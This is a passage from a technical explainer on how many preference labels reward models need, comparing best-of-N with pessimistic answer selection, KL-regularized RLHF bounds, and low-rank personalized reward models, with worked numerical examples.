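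They prove that no method can always do better than a shortfall of

¼ · √(C(x) · ε²(x)),

for coefficients from 16 up to the largest that the model allows. This limit applies however many answers the developer draws. Extra computation can turn up rare answers, but it gives no new information about whether the reward model scores them correctly.

### Why drawing more answers can make things worse

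Drawing more answers makes best-of-N more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to pick one that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues' bound has one term for each effect. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most about C(x)/N + √N · ε(x). The table gives the two terms for C(x) = 16 and ε(x) = 0.01.

| Answers drawn, N | Risk of missing good answers | Risk of exploiting errors | Total |
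|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best N here is about 200. It depends on C(x) and ε(x), so it differs from prompt to prompt, and a developer cannot determine it from the scores. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the shortfall does grow like √N · ε(x), so the decline at large N is not an artifact of the proof. They also show that in some cases no choice of N reaches the limit set by coverage.

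Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, does reach it, up to a constant factor. It draws N answers, calculates a cut-off score λ, and returns one answer at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. A parameter β controls how cautious the method is by determining λ, which is set so that the average excess over λ equals β, counting the excess as zero for scores below λ.

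For example, if four answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55. The top two answers exceed it by 0.35 and 0.05, so the method is seven times as likely to choose the first as the second. With β = 0.2, the cut-off falls to about 0.37, and the top three answers have chances of roughly 67%, 29% and 4%. Best-of-N would always return the first answer. Spreading the choice limits the damage if the top score is a mistake.

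With the right β, the shortfall is at most on the order of √(C(x) · ε²(x)). For the numbers in the table, that is 0.04, compared with 0.22 for best-of-N at its best. Reaching this bound takes at least a few hundred draws, and drawing more does not weaken the guarantee. But the right β also depends on C(x) and ε(x), so the developer still has to tune it.

The gap between the two methods is smaller when answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-N is then nearly optimal if N is well chosen, and Huang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 answers per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised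 accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but not the best N for best-of-N.

A simpler way to spread the choice is to draw N answers and pick one at random, with each answer's probability rising exponentially with its score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that this helps mainly when the reward model is poor.

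### A promise in terms of win rates

Squared error is an awkward measure for a reward model trained on comparisons, because doubling every score changes ε(x) but not the answer that best-of-N returns. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use e, the share of the time that the reward model puts two of the language model's answers to the prompt in the wrong order. They judge the selected answer by its win rate, the chance that it is truly better than an ordinary answer from the same language model, with ties counting half.

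By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but it still gets worse when N is too large. Sriraman and Block remove that problem with a small change. Instead of the top answer, the developer returns a random one from the top 1/M of the N answers. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, for example, the developer picks at random from the top 50.

Two steps of their proof combine into a concrete promise. According to the reward model, an answer from the top 1/M beats an ordinary answer with probability 1 − 1/(2M). Restricting the choice to the top 1/M makes each answer at most M times as likely as before, so the reward model's mistakes can lower the win rate by at most M · e. When N is large, the true win rate is therefore at least

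1 − 1/(2M) − M · e.

If the reward model misorders 1% of pairs, choosing from its top seventh of answers guarantees a win rate of about 86%. Choosing only from the top twentieth lowers the guarantee to 77.5%. If the reward model misorders 10% of pairs, the best guarantee is only about 55%, compared with 50% for an ordinary answer. These are worst cases, in which all the mistakes involve the answers that the reward model scores highest. The result may be much better in practice, but the error rate alone does not guarantee it.

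A high win rate also does not measure the size of the losses. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model can order nearly all pairs correctly and still lead to a large shortfall in expected reward, because a few rare answers may be far better or far worse than the rest.

### From the average to a single prompt

All these bounds depend on the reward model's error at the prompt in question, which is unknown if nobody has labelled that prompt. Labels from other prompts usually control only the average error over the distribution those prompts came from. The same holds for methods that train the language model directly on labels. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds the pessimistic method's penalty into training and proves that the number of labels needed then depends on coverage of the policy one hopes to match. For DPO, the number depends on the worst coverage of any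 policy. Neither bound is specific to a particular prompt.

Markov's inequality uses the average squared error to limit the share of prompts that can have large errors. If a share p of prompts each have a squared error of at least t, they contribute at least p · t to the average, so p is at most the average divided by t. Suppose that ε²(x) averages 0.0001 over all prompts, which matches the error of 0.01 used above. The table shows how many prompts could have larger errors, and what the pessimistic method could then guarantee if C(x) = 16 everywhere, again leaving out constants.

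| Error ε(x) of at least | Largest possible share of prompts | Out of a million prompts | Shortfall allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% | 250,000 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 40,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.16% | 1,600 | 1.00 |

The bound would permit the worst possible answer on 1,600 prompts in a million. The rows are alternatives, since each assumes that the whole error budget goes to prompts at that level. The inequality cannot be improved without more information, because the errors could be spread as any one of the rows describes.

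The calculation also works for groups of prompts, such as those in one language or on one medical topic. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) applies it to prediction intervals, such as a range that should contain a patient's change in blood pressure. If the overall failure rate is at most α · δ, the failure rate within any group that makes up at least a share δ of the population is at most α. Promising 95% success in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population therefore requires 99.5% success overall.

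Extending this promise to small groups takes many more labelled prompts. To promise a 95% success rate in every group that makes up 1% of prompts, the overall failure rate must be at most 0.05%, a hundred times lower than 5%. In Hanneke, Wang and Xu's formula, the number of labelled prompts grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the overall failure rate, so this promise would take at least a hundred times as many labelled prompts as a 5% overall failure rate.

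Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, hardly any method can do better than this detour through the overall rate. A promise for each individual is even harder. If no single value of the patient's characteristics has positive probability, any method that keeps such a promise for every possible population must give intervals of infinite expected length. Their theorem is about numerical predictions rather than choosing answers, but the reason is the same as with the coins. The data cannot rule out that the next case is unlike all the others.

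A developer can make more useful promises about groups of prompts named in advance, because people can label a separate test sample for each group. If a method makes no mistakes on 300 random prompts from a group, its failure rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence. Checking 50 groups takes 15,000 labels and gives no assurance about kinds of prompts that nobody thought to list.

A developer can promise something about an unlabelled prompt only with an assumption that relates its rewards to those of labelled prompts. For instance, if the reward is the same weighted sum of features for every prompt, the developer can check whether the labels provide information about the features that distinguish the new prompt's answers. In Das and colleagues' example, this check would have flagged the odd prompt before anyone answered it, because none of the labels concerned its second feature.

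## How much does one reward function for all prompts save?

A dataset with 200,000 answers typically has 100,000 preference labels, but estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of 2.4 million labels. Reward models can be trained on so few labels because they compute scores from features that recur across prompts.

Sun and colleagues trace this approach to 1973, when Springall proposed modeling each competitor's strength as a weighted sum of known characteristics. An analyst can then use a football team's line-up and budget to predict how it will do before it has played a match. For a reward model, the characteristics are the features of the prompt and answer.

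Sun and colleagues also prove how quickly a neural network can learn the reward from d such features. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the features, with a number s that is larger for smoother functions. In the most favourable version of their theorem, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the predicted preference probabilities after n labels (a form of KL divergence) shrinks like

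n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The number of prompts does not appear, but d, the number of features, is in the exponent. With s = 2 and four features, the exponent is −1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. With 64 features, the exponent is −1/17, and it takes about 131,000 times as many. So many labels are needed because a smooth function can behave differently in every region of feature space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with d.

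Clear preferences reduce the number of labels needed. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far, on average, the answers a neural reward model picks fall short of the best ones. With s = 2 and four features, halving this bound takes 4,096 times as many labels if the best answer may be only barely better than the next. If the best answer is always clearly better, the factor approaches 16, because the model can make moderate errors and still rank that answer first.

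### When the reward is a weighted sum

A stronger assumption moves d out of the exponent. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ · φ(x, y). For label i, let zᵢ be the feature vector of the first answer minus that of the second. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(first answer preferred) = σ(θ · zᵢ),

which is ordinary logistic regression, the method that medical researchers use to predict a disease from age and blood pressure. Each label adds one row to the data, and its prompt matters only through zᵢ.

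The error of the fitted weights θ̂ depends on how noisy the labels are and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Let hᵢ be 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the true probability that hᵢ = 1. At the true weights, the gradient of the average loss is the average of (pᵢ − hᵢ) · zᵢ, which would be zero without noise. Each hᵢ has variance at most 1/4, so the gradient's covariance is at most V/(4n), where V is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, a d × d matrix that measures how much the labelled pairs vary in each direction.

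The curvature of the loss is at least γV, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences in the data. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives the approximate error in θ̂. The average squared error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the labelled pairs, is then at most

trace(V⁻¹V)/(4γ²n) = d/(4γ²n)

in expectation. The d comes from the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of a d × d identity matrix. Each direction in which the features can vary contributes one unit of noise, and the number of prompts M never enters the calculation.

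Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n). No method can improve the dependence on d and n. If most comparisons are close, γ is about 1/4 and the expected error above is about 4d/n.

### An example with 100,000 prompts

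The same formula gives the error when prompts are treated separately. With two answers per prompt, there is one reward difference to learn for each prompt. If each of the M prompts has its own feature, d equals M and the error is 4M/n. One reward function with d shared features therefore reduces the error by a factor of about M/d.

About 100 labels are enough to tell a 60–40 preference from a tie at one prompt, so treating M = 100,000 prompts separately takes 10 million labels. A shared reward function needs 100 labels per feature. With d = 4,096 features, the length of the vectors inside Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Sun and colleagues use, the total is about 410,000 labels. In both cases, the typical error in a reward difference is √(4/100) = 0.2, and a 60–40 preference corresponds to a difference of 0.4.

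| Prompts | Labels, each prompt separately | Labels, one reward function | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 410,000 | 2.4 times |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 410,000 | 24 times |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 410,000 | 2,400 times |

There is no saving when there are fewer prompts than features. With 1,000 prompts, the 1,000 feature differences are generally linearly independent, so the weights can be chosen to produce any combination of preferences. Labels on one prompt then provide no evidence about another. The saving grows with the number of answers per prompt, because learning each prompt separately means learning 19 differences for a prompt with 20 answers, instead of one for a prompt with two.

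The calculation assumes that the features are correct, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals the true reward. If none does, extra labels cannot remove the resulting error. It also assumes that the labelled pairs are well spread over the directions that matter later. The error of 0.2 is an average over pairs like the labelled ones. For a particular prompt with feature difference z, the standard error is about

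2 · √(zᵀV⁻¹z / n).

Over the labelled pairs, zᵀV⁻¹z averages exactly d. At a prompt where it is 25 times that, the standard error is 1.0, which is far too large to detect a 60–40 preference. If z points in a direction that no labelled pair covers, as at the odd prompt Das and colleagues constructed, the labels provide no information about which response is preferred.

### From reward errors to chosen answers

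Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four answers in which picking the one with the highest fitted reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best answer, however many labels there are. A pessimistic rule succeeds in the same case. It considers every weight vector consistent with the labels, finds the lowest reward each way of answering gets under any of them, and picks the way whose lowest reward is highest. This penalizes answers with features that are rare in the labelled data.

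For the pessimistic rule, the shortfall is at most on the order of

Λ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The factor Λ measures how poorly the labelled pairs cover the features of the best answers. Labelled answers usually come from the model itself, so Λ tends to be large when the model seldom writes good ones. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of labels needed to bring it down to ε is proportional to dΛ²/ε². A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this growth with d, Λ and 1/ε.

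### What a penalty on departure changes

These results concern the plain reward of the chosen answers, but RLHF and DPO maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the number of labels needed for this objective can grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Without the penalty, the learned policy switches abruptly from one answer to another when their scores cross. If the reward model misjudges the difference between two answers by Δ, the policy can lose up to Δ in reward. With the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), which changes gradually with the reward. The objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward model lowers it in proportion to the error's square. This shortfall is about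 the variance of the error r̂ − r across the policy's answers, divided by 2β. With n labels, the squared error shrinks like d/n, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes about d/(βε) labels.

For example, suppose the original model produces two answers equally often, β is 1, and the better answer's reward is 0.4 higher. The best penalized policy produces the better answer 60% of the time. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the learned policy produces the better one 50% of the time, and the shortfall is 0.02. Halving the reward model's error, so that it estimates the difference as 0.2, reduces the shortfall to 0.005.

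The penalty can reduce the number of samples needed only when the tolerance ε is small. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the penalty can reduce it by at most a factor of β/ε. That factor is 100 when β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, and it falls to 1 as ε approaches β.

The ε in these results also measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best penalized policy, rather than of the highest-reward policy. In the example, even the best penalized policy gives the worse answer 40% of the time, so its average reward is 0.16 below that of always giving the better one. A developer who cares about the reward without the penalty has to make β small, and then the number of labels needed rises again.

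### The size of the class and coverage

Zhao and colleagues replace d with the logarithm of a covering number G, because they do not assume that the reward is a weighted sum. G is the smallest number of reward functions such that every function in the class is close to one of them at every prompt and answer. If a grid of 100 values for each of 4,096 weights is fine enough for a weighted sum, G is 100^4,096, but log G is only about 19,000. A richer class has a larger log G, and the number of prompts again does not matter.

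Coverage can cancel most of the gain from the penalty. The method in Zhao and colleagues' 2024 work collects labels in two stages and needs on the order of

max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) · log G

of them. D² compares how much two candidate reward functions can disagree about a single answer with how much they disagree on average over the original model's answers. It is large if the candidates agree on nearly everything the model writes but differ sharply on something rare. For a weighted sum, D² is on the order of d even when the data are spread in the best possible way.

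Ignoring constants, with D² = 4,096 and β = 0.1, the coverage term is about 410,000, whereas 1/(βε) is only 10,000 at ε = 0.001. The coverage term therefore determines the bound, which is 2.4 times lower than one proportional to 1/ε². Without the coverage term, it would be 100 times lower. The number of labels required by the guarantee starts to grow like 1/ε only when ε falls below about 0.00002.

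A later paper, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), removes the coverage condition when people give numerical scores. Its method adds a bonus to uncertain answers so that it tries them. The number of scores it needs grows with the eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits all the earlier data can still predict new data badly.

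*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtains the 1/ε rate for preference labels without a bonus or pessimism. The method fits a reward function to the labels so far, trains the penalized policy on it, and compares an answer from this policy with one from the original model. It works because the penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy is at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the original model to give any particular answer, so the original model can already produce every answer the policy can.

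The same factor e^(1/β) multiplies the bound on cumulative shortfall. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so under a weak penalty the guarantee is better than one proportional to 1/ε² only when ε is extremely small. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension but introduce a factor e^(2/β)/β, which is nearly five billion for β = 0.1. They conclude that the simple method has the better guarantee under a strong penalty, while a bonus for uncertain answers gives the better one as the penalty weakens.

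### The range of rewards

Lopsided comparisons also produce large constants. The bound for a weighted sum contains 1/γ², and the slope γ falls as the largest reward difference grows. The bound is 31 times as large as for near-ties when the largest difference is 3, and 75,000 times as large when it is 7. These factors assume the worst case, in which every labelled pair is that lopsided.

When one answer is much better than another, people need only a few labels to show which is better. But ranking good answers by comparing them only with bad ones can take many more labels than comparing the good ones with each other. Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 7 and 6, and people compare each with a poor answer whose reward is 0. A wins 99.9% of the time and B wins 99.8%. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 11,000 labels. If people compare A with B directly, A wins 73% of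 the time, and about 19 labels are enough.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this as why earlier bounds on the number of labels needed, when labels are collected during training, grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Many methods compare the current model's answers with the original model's. As training proceeds, the current model wins nearly every time, even when its answers could still be much better.

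The solution is to keep updating the model that supplies one of the two answers in each comparison. Training runs in intervals, and throughout each interval that answer comes from a fixed earlier version of the model being trained. At the end of the interval, the newly trained model replaces the earlier version. Both answers improve together, so the comparisons remain informative. The number of labels needed then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, which settles a question earlier researchers had left open.

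In Luo and colleagues' theorem, clear preferences help by making the final choice less sensitive to errors in the reward, though they don't make the reward easier to estimate.

### Where the features come from

A saving of M/d requires d useful features supplied in advance, usually from a pretrained language model. Pretraining uses no preference labels, because the model learns by predicting the next piece of ordinary text. To predict well, the model has to represent properties that recur across prompts, such as a text's subject, its tone and whether it answers the question.

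The number of features that matter may be much smaller than the length of the vector. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and answers lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If labelled pairs varied in only 100 directions, 100 labels per direction would come to 10,000. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' observation that developers have built strong open-source chatbots with fewer than 100,000 examples, but that is weak evidence because a chatbot can be good without learning every 60–40 preference. The d/n bound also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas developers often adjust them while training the reward model.

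Developers can train features specifically for judging answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a stage called preference model pretraining, which comes between ordinary pretraining and training on the target labels. This stage used millions of pairs of better and worse texts from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer websites), Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. Askell, Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on small datasets about summaries, everyday situations and ethical judgements.

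With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved average accuracy for models above about one billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, though less. The stage helped even when the forum data had little obvious similarity to the target task, as one would expect if it improved features that many tasks share. However, only some of the target datasets contained people's preferences between answers, while others had a correct choice.

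Askell and colleagues also compared two ways of training on the forum data: learning the full ranking of texts, and learning only to mark each text as good or bad. The simpler task gave about 5% higher accuracy after 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2% higher after 5,000. They think this is because a detailed ranking from one source can conflict with the ranking that the target task requires, so the model first has to unlearn it. An experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

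*WorldPM* (2025) extends the approach with a larger study of forum preferences, mainly from Stack Exchange. After this pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned models on three human preference datasets with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Performance improved by more than 5% on many of the main subtasks. These are gains at a fixed number of labels, so they don't show how many labels the pretraining replaced. Measuring that would require training a model without the pretraining on more and more labels until it performed as well.

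Forum votes are also human judgements, though nobody has to pay for them again. Using them shares labels across prompts on a very large scale. How much they help depends on whether forum users value the same things as the people the model will serve. In *WorldPM*, performance on subjective evaluations did not consistently improve as pretraining grew, so a developer who wants to match a particular group's taste may still need labels from that group.

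## What can be saved in theory by sharing across people, tasks and styles?

A reward function that covers every prompt can still be wrong for a particular person. If 1,000 people have different tastes, a developer who wants to satisfy each of them needs 1,000 reward functions. With 4,096 features and 100 labels per feature, fitting each function separately would take about 410,000 labels from each person.

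Low-rank reward models need fewer labels because they assume that tastes differ in only a few ways. There are T reward functions, one for each person, task or style, and each is a weighted mixture of the same k shared functions:

r_t(x, y) = w_t1 · f_1(x, y) + … + w_tk · f_k(x, y).

The weights show how much person t cares about what each function rewards, such as brevity or warmth. Each shared function is a weighted sum of the d features, f_j(x, y) = b_j · φ(x, y). The name comes from linear algebra. If the feature weights of all T reward functions form the columns of a matrix, that matrix has rank at most k.

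Separate reward functions have Td unknown numbers in total. The low-rank model has dk for the shared functions and Tk for the mixing weights. The table uses d = 4,096 and k = 10.

| People, T | Unknowns separately, Td | Unknowns together, dk + Tk | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40,960 | 41,060 | none |
| 100 | 409,600 | 41,960 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 4.1 million | 50,960 | 80 times |
| 100,000 | 410 million | 1.04 million | 390 times |

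Sharing saves nothing with only ten people, because any ten reward functions can be written as mixtures of ten shared ones. As more people are added, the saving approaches a factor of d/k (4,096/10, or about 410). If the shared functions are already known, each new person adds 10 unknowns instead of 4,096.

If each unknown again took 100 labels, 1,000 people would each have to supply about 5,100 labels, and a newcomer would have to supply 1,000. The total for the original 1,000 people would be 5.1 million, 12 times as many as a single reward function for everyone would need. With 100,000 people, each would supply about 1,040 labels, nearly all of them to learn that person's own ten weights. These figures are rough estimates. The developer has to learn the weights and the functions they multiply at the same time, and an error in a shared function affects everyone who uses it.

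### Guarantees for each person

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, turn the count into a guarantee. Each of T people labels m pairs of answers. The method finds the shared functions and mixing weights that make all the labels most likely, then chooses answers by a pessimistic rule like that of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. If the shared functions are weighted sums of features, each person's shortfall is at most on the order of

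Λ · √(k · (dk + Tk)/(Tm) + k/m),

leaving out logarithms and the effect of the range of rewards. As before, Λ measures how poorly the labelled pairs cover the best answers. The first term comes from errors in the shared functions, which everyone's labels help to reduce. The second comes from errors in a person's own weights.

The first term multiplies the number of unknowns, dk + Tk, by an extra k, so the guaranteed saving is smaller than the number of unknowns suggests. With 1,000 people, the bound is about 520 · Λ²/ε² labels per person, compared with 4,096 · Λ²/ε² for separate reward functions, so the saving is a factor of eight instead of 80. The true requirement may be lower, because Park and colleagues prove only that every method needs on the order of k · Λ²/ε² labels from each person, here 10 · Λ²/ε², however many labels other people supply.

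Lopsided comparisons weaken the guarantee further. If rewards can differ by 3, the first term is about 940 times as large as it is for near-ties, and the second is 31 times as large, the same factor as in the bound for a single reward function.

For a newcomer, the method keeps the learned functions fixed and fits only the ten weights. The newcomer's bound still includes the first term, which only the original people's labels can reduce. Once the newcomer's weights are accurate, more labels from that person hardly improve the bound.

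*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that each person has an ideal point in feature space and prefers the answer closer to it. The ideal points are mixtures of k prototypes. The method must also learn a distance measure shared by everyone, which adds on the order of d² unknowns. Once there are about d² people, the number of labels needed from each person grows with k instead of d. That requires roughly 4,000 people with 64 features, but 17 million with 4,096. The theorem also assumes that the answers' feature vectors are spread evenly over a sphere. It bounds the error in predicting people's choices, averaged over people, not the shortfall of a selected answer.

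PAL's bound for newcomers includes a term on the order of √((d² + dk²)/T), where d is the number of features, k is the number of prototypes and T is the number of original people. This term shrinks only as T grows, because the method must learn from the original people what members of the population have in common, and newcomers come from that same population. With 64 features and ten prototypes, reducing the term to 0.1 would take about a million people, ignoring constants.

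### Enough different people

If nobody in the data cares about humour, the labels contain no information about which answers someone who does would prefer. Theories of multi-task representation learning, which study how to learn shared features from many related tasks, therefore require tasks that differ enough to reveal all k shared functions.

Park and colleagues require that, even in the direction where people's mixing weights are smallest, the average squared weight is at least on the order of 1/k. If every weight vector has length 1 and the vectors are spread evenly over k = 10 directions, the average squared weight is 0.1 in each direction. The weakest direction can fall below this only by a constant factor.

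Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, keep this average in their bound as a number ν, which divides the first term. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 people care about humour, each as much as everyone did in the even case. Then ν falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the first term becomes 100 times as large. Extra labels from the other 990 people would not help with humour. (Liu and colleagues describe a large ν as low diversity, while Park and colleagues call the same property diversity. Both guarantees improve when it is large.)

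Park and colleagues also assume enough labelled pairs for sample averages of the features to be close to their true values. For weighted sums of features, this takes on the order of d pairs. If each person had to supply that many, the guarantee would apply only with thousands of labels per person, and most of the saving would be lost.

The table compares the bounds for people or groups already in the data and omits constants, logarithms, coverage and the range of rewards. For PAL, ε is the error in predicting choices.

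| | Labels per person or group, times 1/ε² | With d = 4,096, k = 10, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward functions | d | 4,096 |
| Park and colleagues | k²(d + T)/T + k | 520 |
| Liu and colleagues, for a weighted sum of features | k(d + T)/(Tν) + k | 520 if ν = 0.1 |
| PAL | (d² + dk)/T + k | 16,800 |
| SharedRep-RLHF | d/T | 4 |
| Minimum for any method (Park and colleagues) | k | 10 |

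### Why a minority still needs its own labels

The figure for *SharedRep-RLHF* is below the minimum. The method addresses a weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that fits a separate reward model for each group of people. If a minority supplies 1,000 of 100,000 labels, its model's error is on the order of √(d/1,000). A lemma in *SharedRep-RLHF* gives an error on the order of √(d/100,000) for every group, which is ten times smaller for the minority.

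The lemma cannot be true in general. If a group has supplied no labels, the data are the same whether its reward is the first shared function or the second, yet the lemma gives a small error bound for that group. The proof combines the errors of all the groups as if they were a single error vector, which is valid only if every group has the same error. A correct bound needs a term for the group's own labels, like the k/m in Park and colleagues' result.

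*SharedRep-RLHF* also presents a proof that separate group models are suboptimal when groups have traits in common. It states that whenever the two methods lead to different policies, the shared method's advantage is at least

ρ · ξ − (a term that shrinks as labels accumulate),

where ρ is the probability of the rarest prompt. The number ξ is a gap in reward that every candidate reward function must show between any two answers to at least one prompt. But the candidates, as defined in the paper, include a function that gives every answer a reward of zero. This makes ξ zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any advantage. Even without that function, ρ is at most one in a million if there are a million prompts. The theorem also relies on the faulty lemma.

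In this linear model, the low-rank assumption helps only when there are many more groups than shared functions. With only two groups, it cannot help. If there are at least two shared functions, one can be the first group's reward and another the second group's, so the joint model allows exactly the same pairs of reward functions as two separate models and has the same best fit to the labels. The experiments in *SharedRep-RLHF* used two groups, so the gains it reports must come from something outside the linear theory, such as how the neural network trains.

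### The bias from using too few shared functions

Real tastes are unlikely to be exact mixtures of ten functions. Liu and colleagues allow for this in their analysis of a method based on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. In this method, everyone shares the first thin matrix, and each person has their own second matrix.

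Sharing one of the two matrices only halves the count, which is much less than the 80-fold saving calculated earlier. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and k = 10, separate adjustments for 1,000 people contain 82 million numbers, and the shared version contains 41 million because each person still adds 40,960. The 80-fold saving requires each person's part to be a short list of weights.

Let R be the average squared length of the part of people's true adjustments that the best k shared directions leave out. Liu and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall then has the form

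√(estimation error + √R/ν),

again without constants. More labels reduce the estimation error but not the bias term √R/ν. If R = 0.0001 and ν = 0.1, the bias alone allows a shortfall of about 0.32. This is probably pessimistic. A developer who knew the best directions and weights would typically misjudge reward differences by only about 0.01, if the reward is a weighted sum and the feature vectors of two answers are at most 1 apart. The bound is larger because the part left out can also distort the estimates of the shared directions.

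Increasing k by one lowers the bias but adds d unknowns, plus one for each person. The bound for an individual also contains the squared length of the part left out for that person, so the guarantee is weaker than average for someone with unusual tastes. Liu and colleagues give the number of labels as proportional to 1/ε, but the square root in their theorem makes it 1/ε².

Grouping people into clusters involves the same compromise. Park and colleagues analyse a version in which everyone in a cluster shares a reward function. With few clusters, people with different tastes have to share one. Adding clusters makes the members of each more alike, but there are more functions to learn and the estimation error rises. This error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels per person, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

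### A new style outside the span

A newcomer's reward must also lie in the span of the functions that the model has already learned, meaning it must be a linear combination of them. Suppose there are three features, brevity, warmth and humour, but everyone in the data cares only about brevity and warmth, in different proportions. The model then learns two shared functions, neither of which depends on humour. Then a newcomer arrives whose true weights are 1 for brevity, 0 for warmth and 2 for humour.

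Suppose the newcomer labels many pairs in which one answer is shorter and the other is funnier, with a feature difference of (1, 0, −1). The reward difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so the newcomer picks the shorter answer 27% of the time. The model can match this only by giving brevity a weight of −1. That weight predicts these labels as well as possible, but it wrongly implies that the newcomer dislikes short answers. If two answers are equally funny and one is shorter, with a difference of (1, 0, 0), the newcomer prefers the shorter one 73% of the time and the model picks the longer one. Even a million more labels on pairs like the first would not correct this error, because the weight that best fits them is still −1.

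More varied pairs do not solve the problem. To choose correctly, the model needs a negative weight on brevity in the first comparison and a positive weight in the second. It also predicts a tie between any two answers that differ only in humour, although the newcomer picks the funnier one 88% of the time.

A developer who thinks to test for this failure can detect it with about seven labels on pairs that differ only in humour, which is enough to tell an 88% preference from a tie. Correcting it takes far more labels because a new shared function has d unknowns. With 4,096 features, that again means about 410,000 labels, from this person or from others with the same taste.

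PAL imposes a stricter condition because its mixing weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If one prototype gives brevity a weight of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, no mixture of the two can give it a weight of 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of prototypes does not generalize to new people whose preferences fall outside this range.

### Many values in one model

A developer may also want a single model to learn many values, such as kindness, caution and a taste for risk. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) studies this case for direct preference optimization. In the paper's setting, the model reads a statement and answers yes or no to whether it would say such a thing. Each of the K value concepts has Q training examples and its own direction in feature space, orthogonal to the others.

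For statements that the model has not seen, they bound the error rate after a limited amount of training by

2KQ² · e^(−Q^(1/4)/6).

To keep this bound constant as K grows, Q must also grow, roughly as (log K)⁴ when K is large. An online summary of the paper's published version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025), gives slower growth, proportional to log K. In both cases, adding concepts slightly raises the number of labels needed per concept, so the total number of labels grows a little faster than K.

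The 2024 bound is far too loose to use for planning. With one concept, it falls below 100% only when Q reaches about 5.6 billion. With 100 concepts, Q must reach 8.8 billion per concept. This is only 1.6 times as many, so the required Q depends only weakly on the number of concepts, K.

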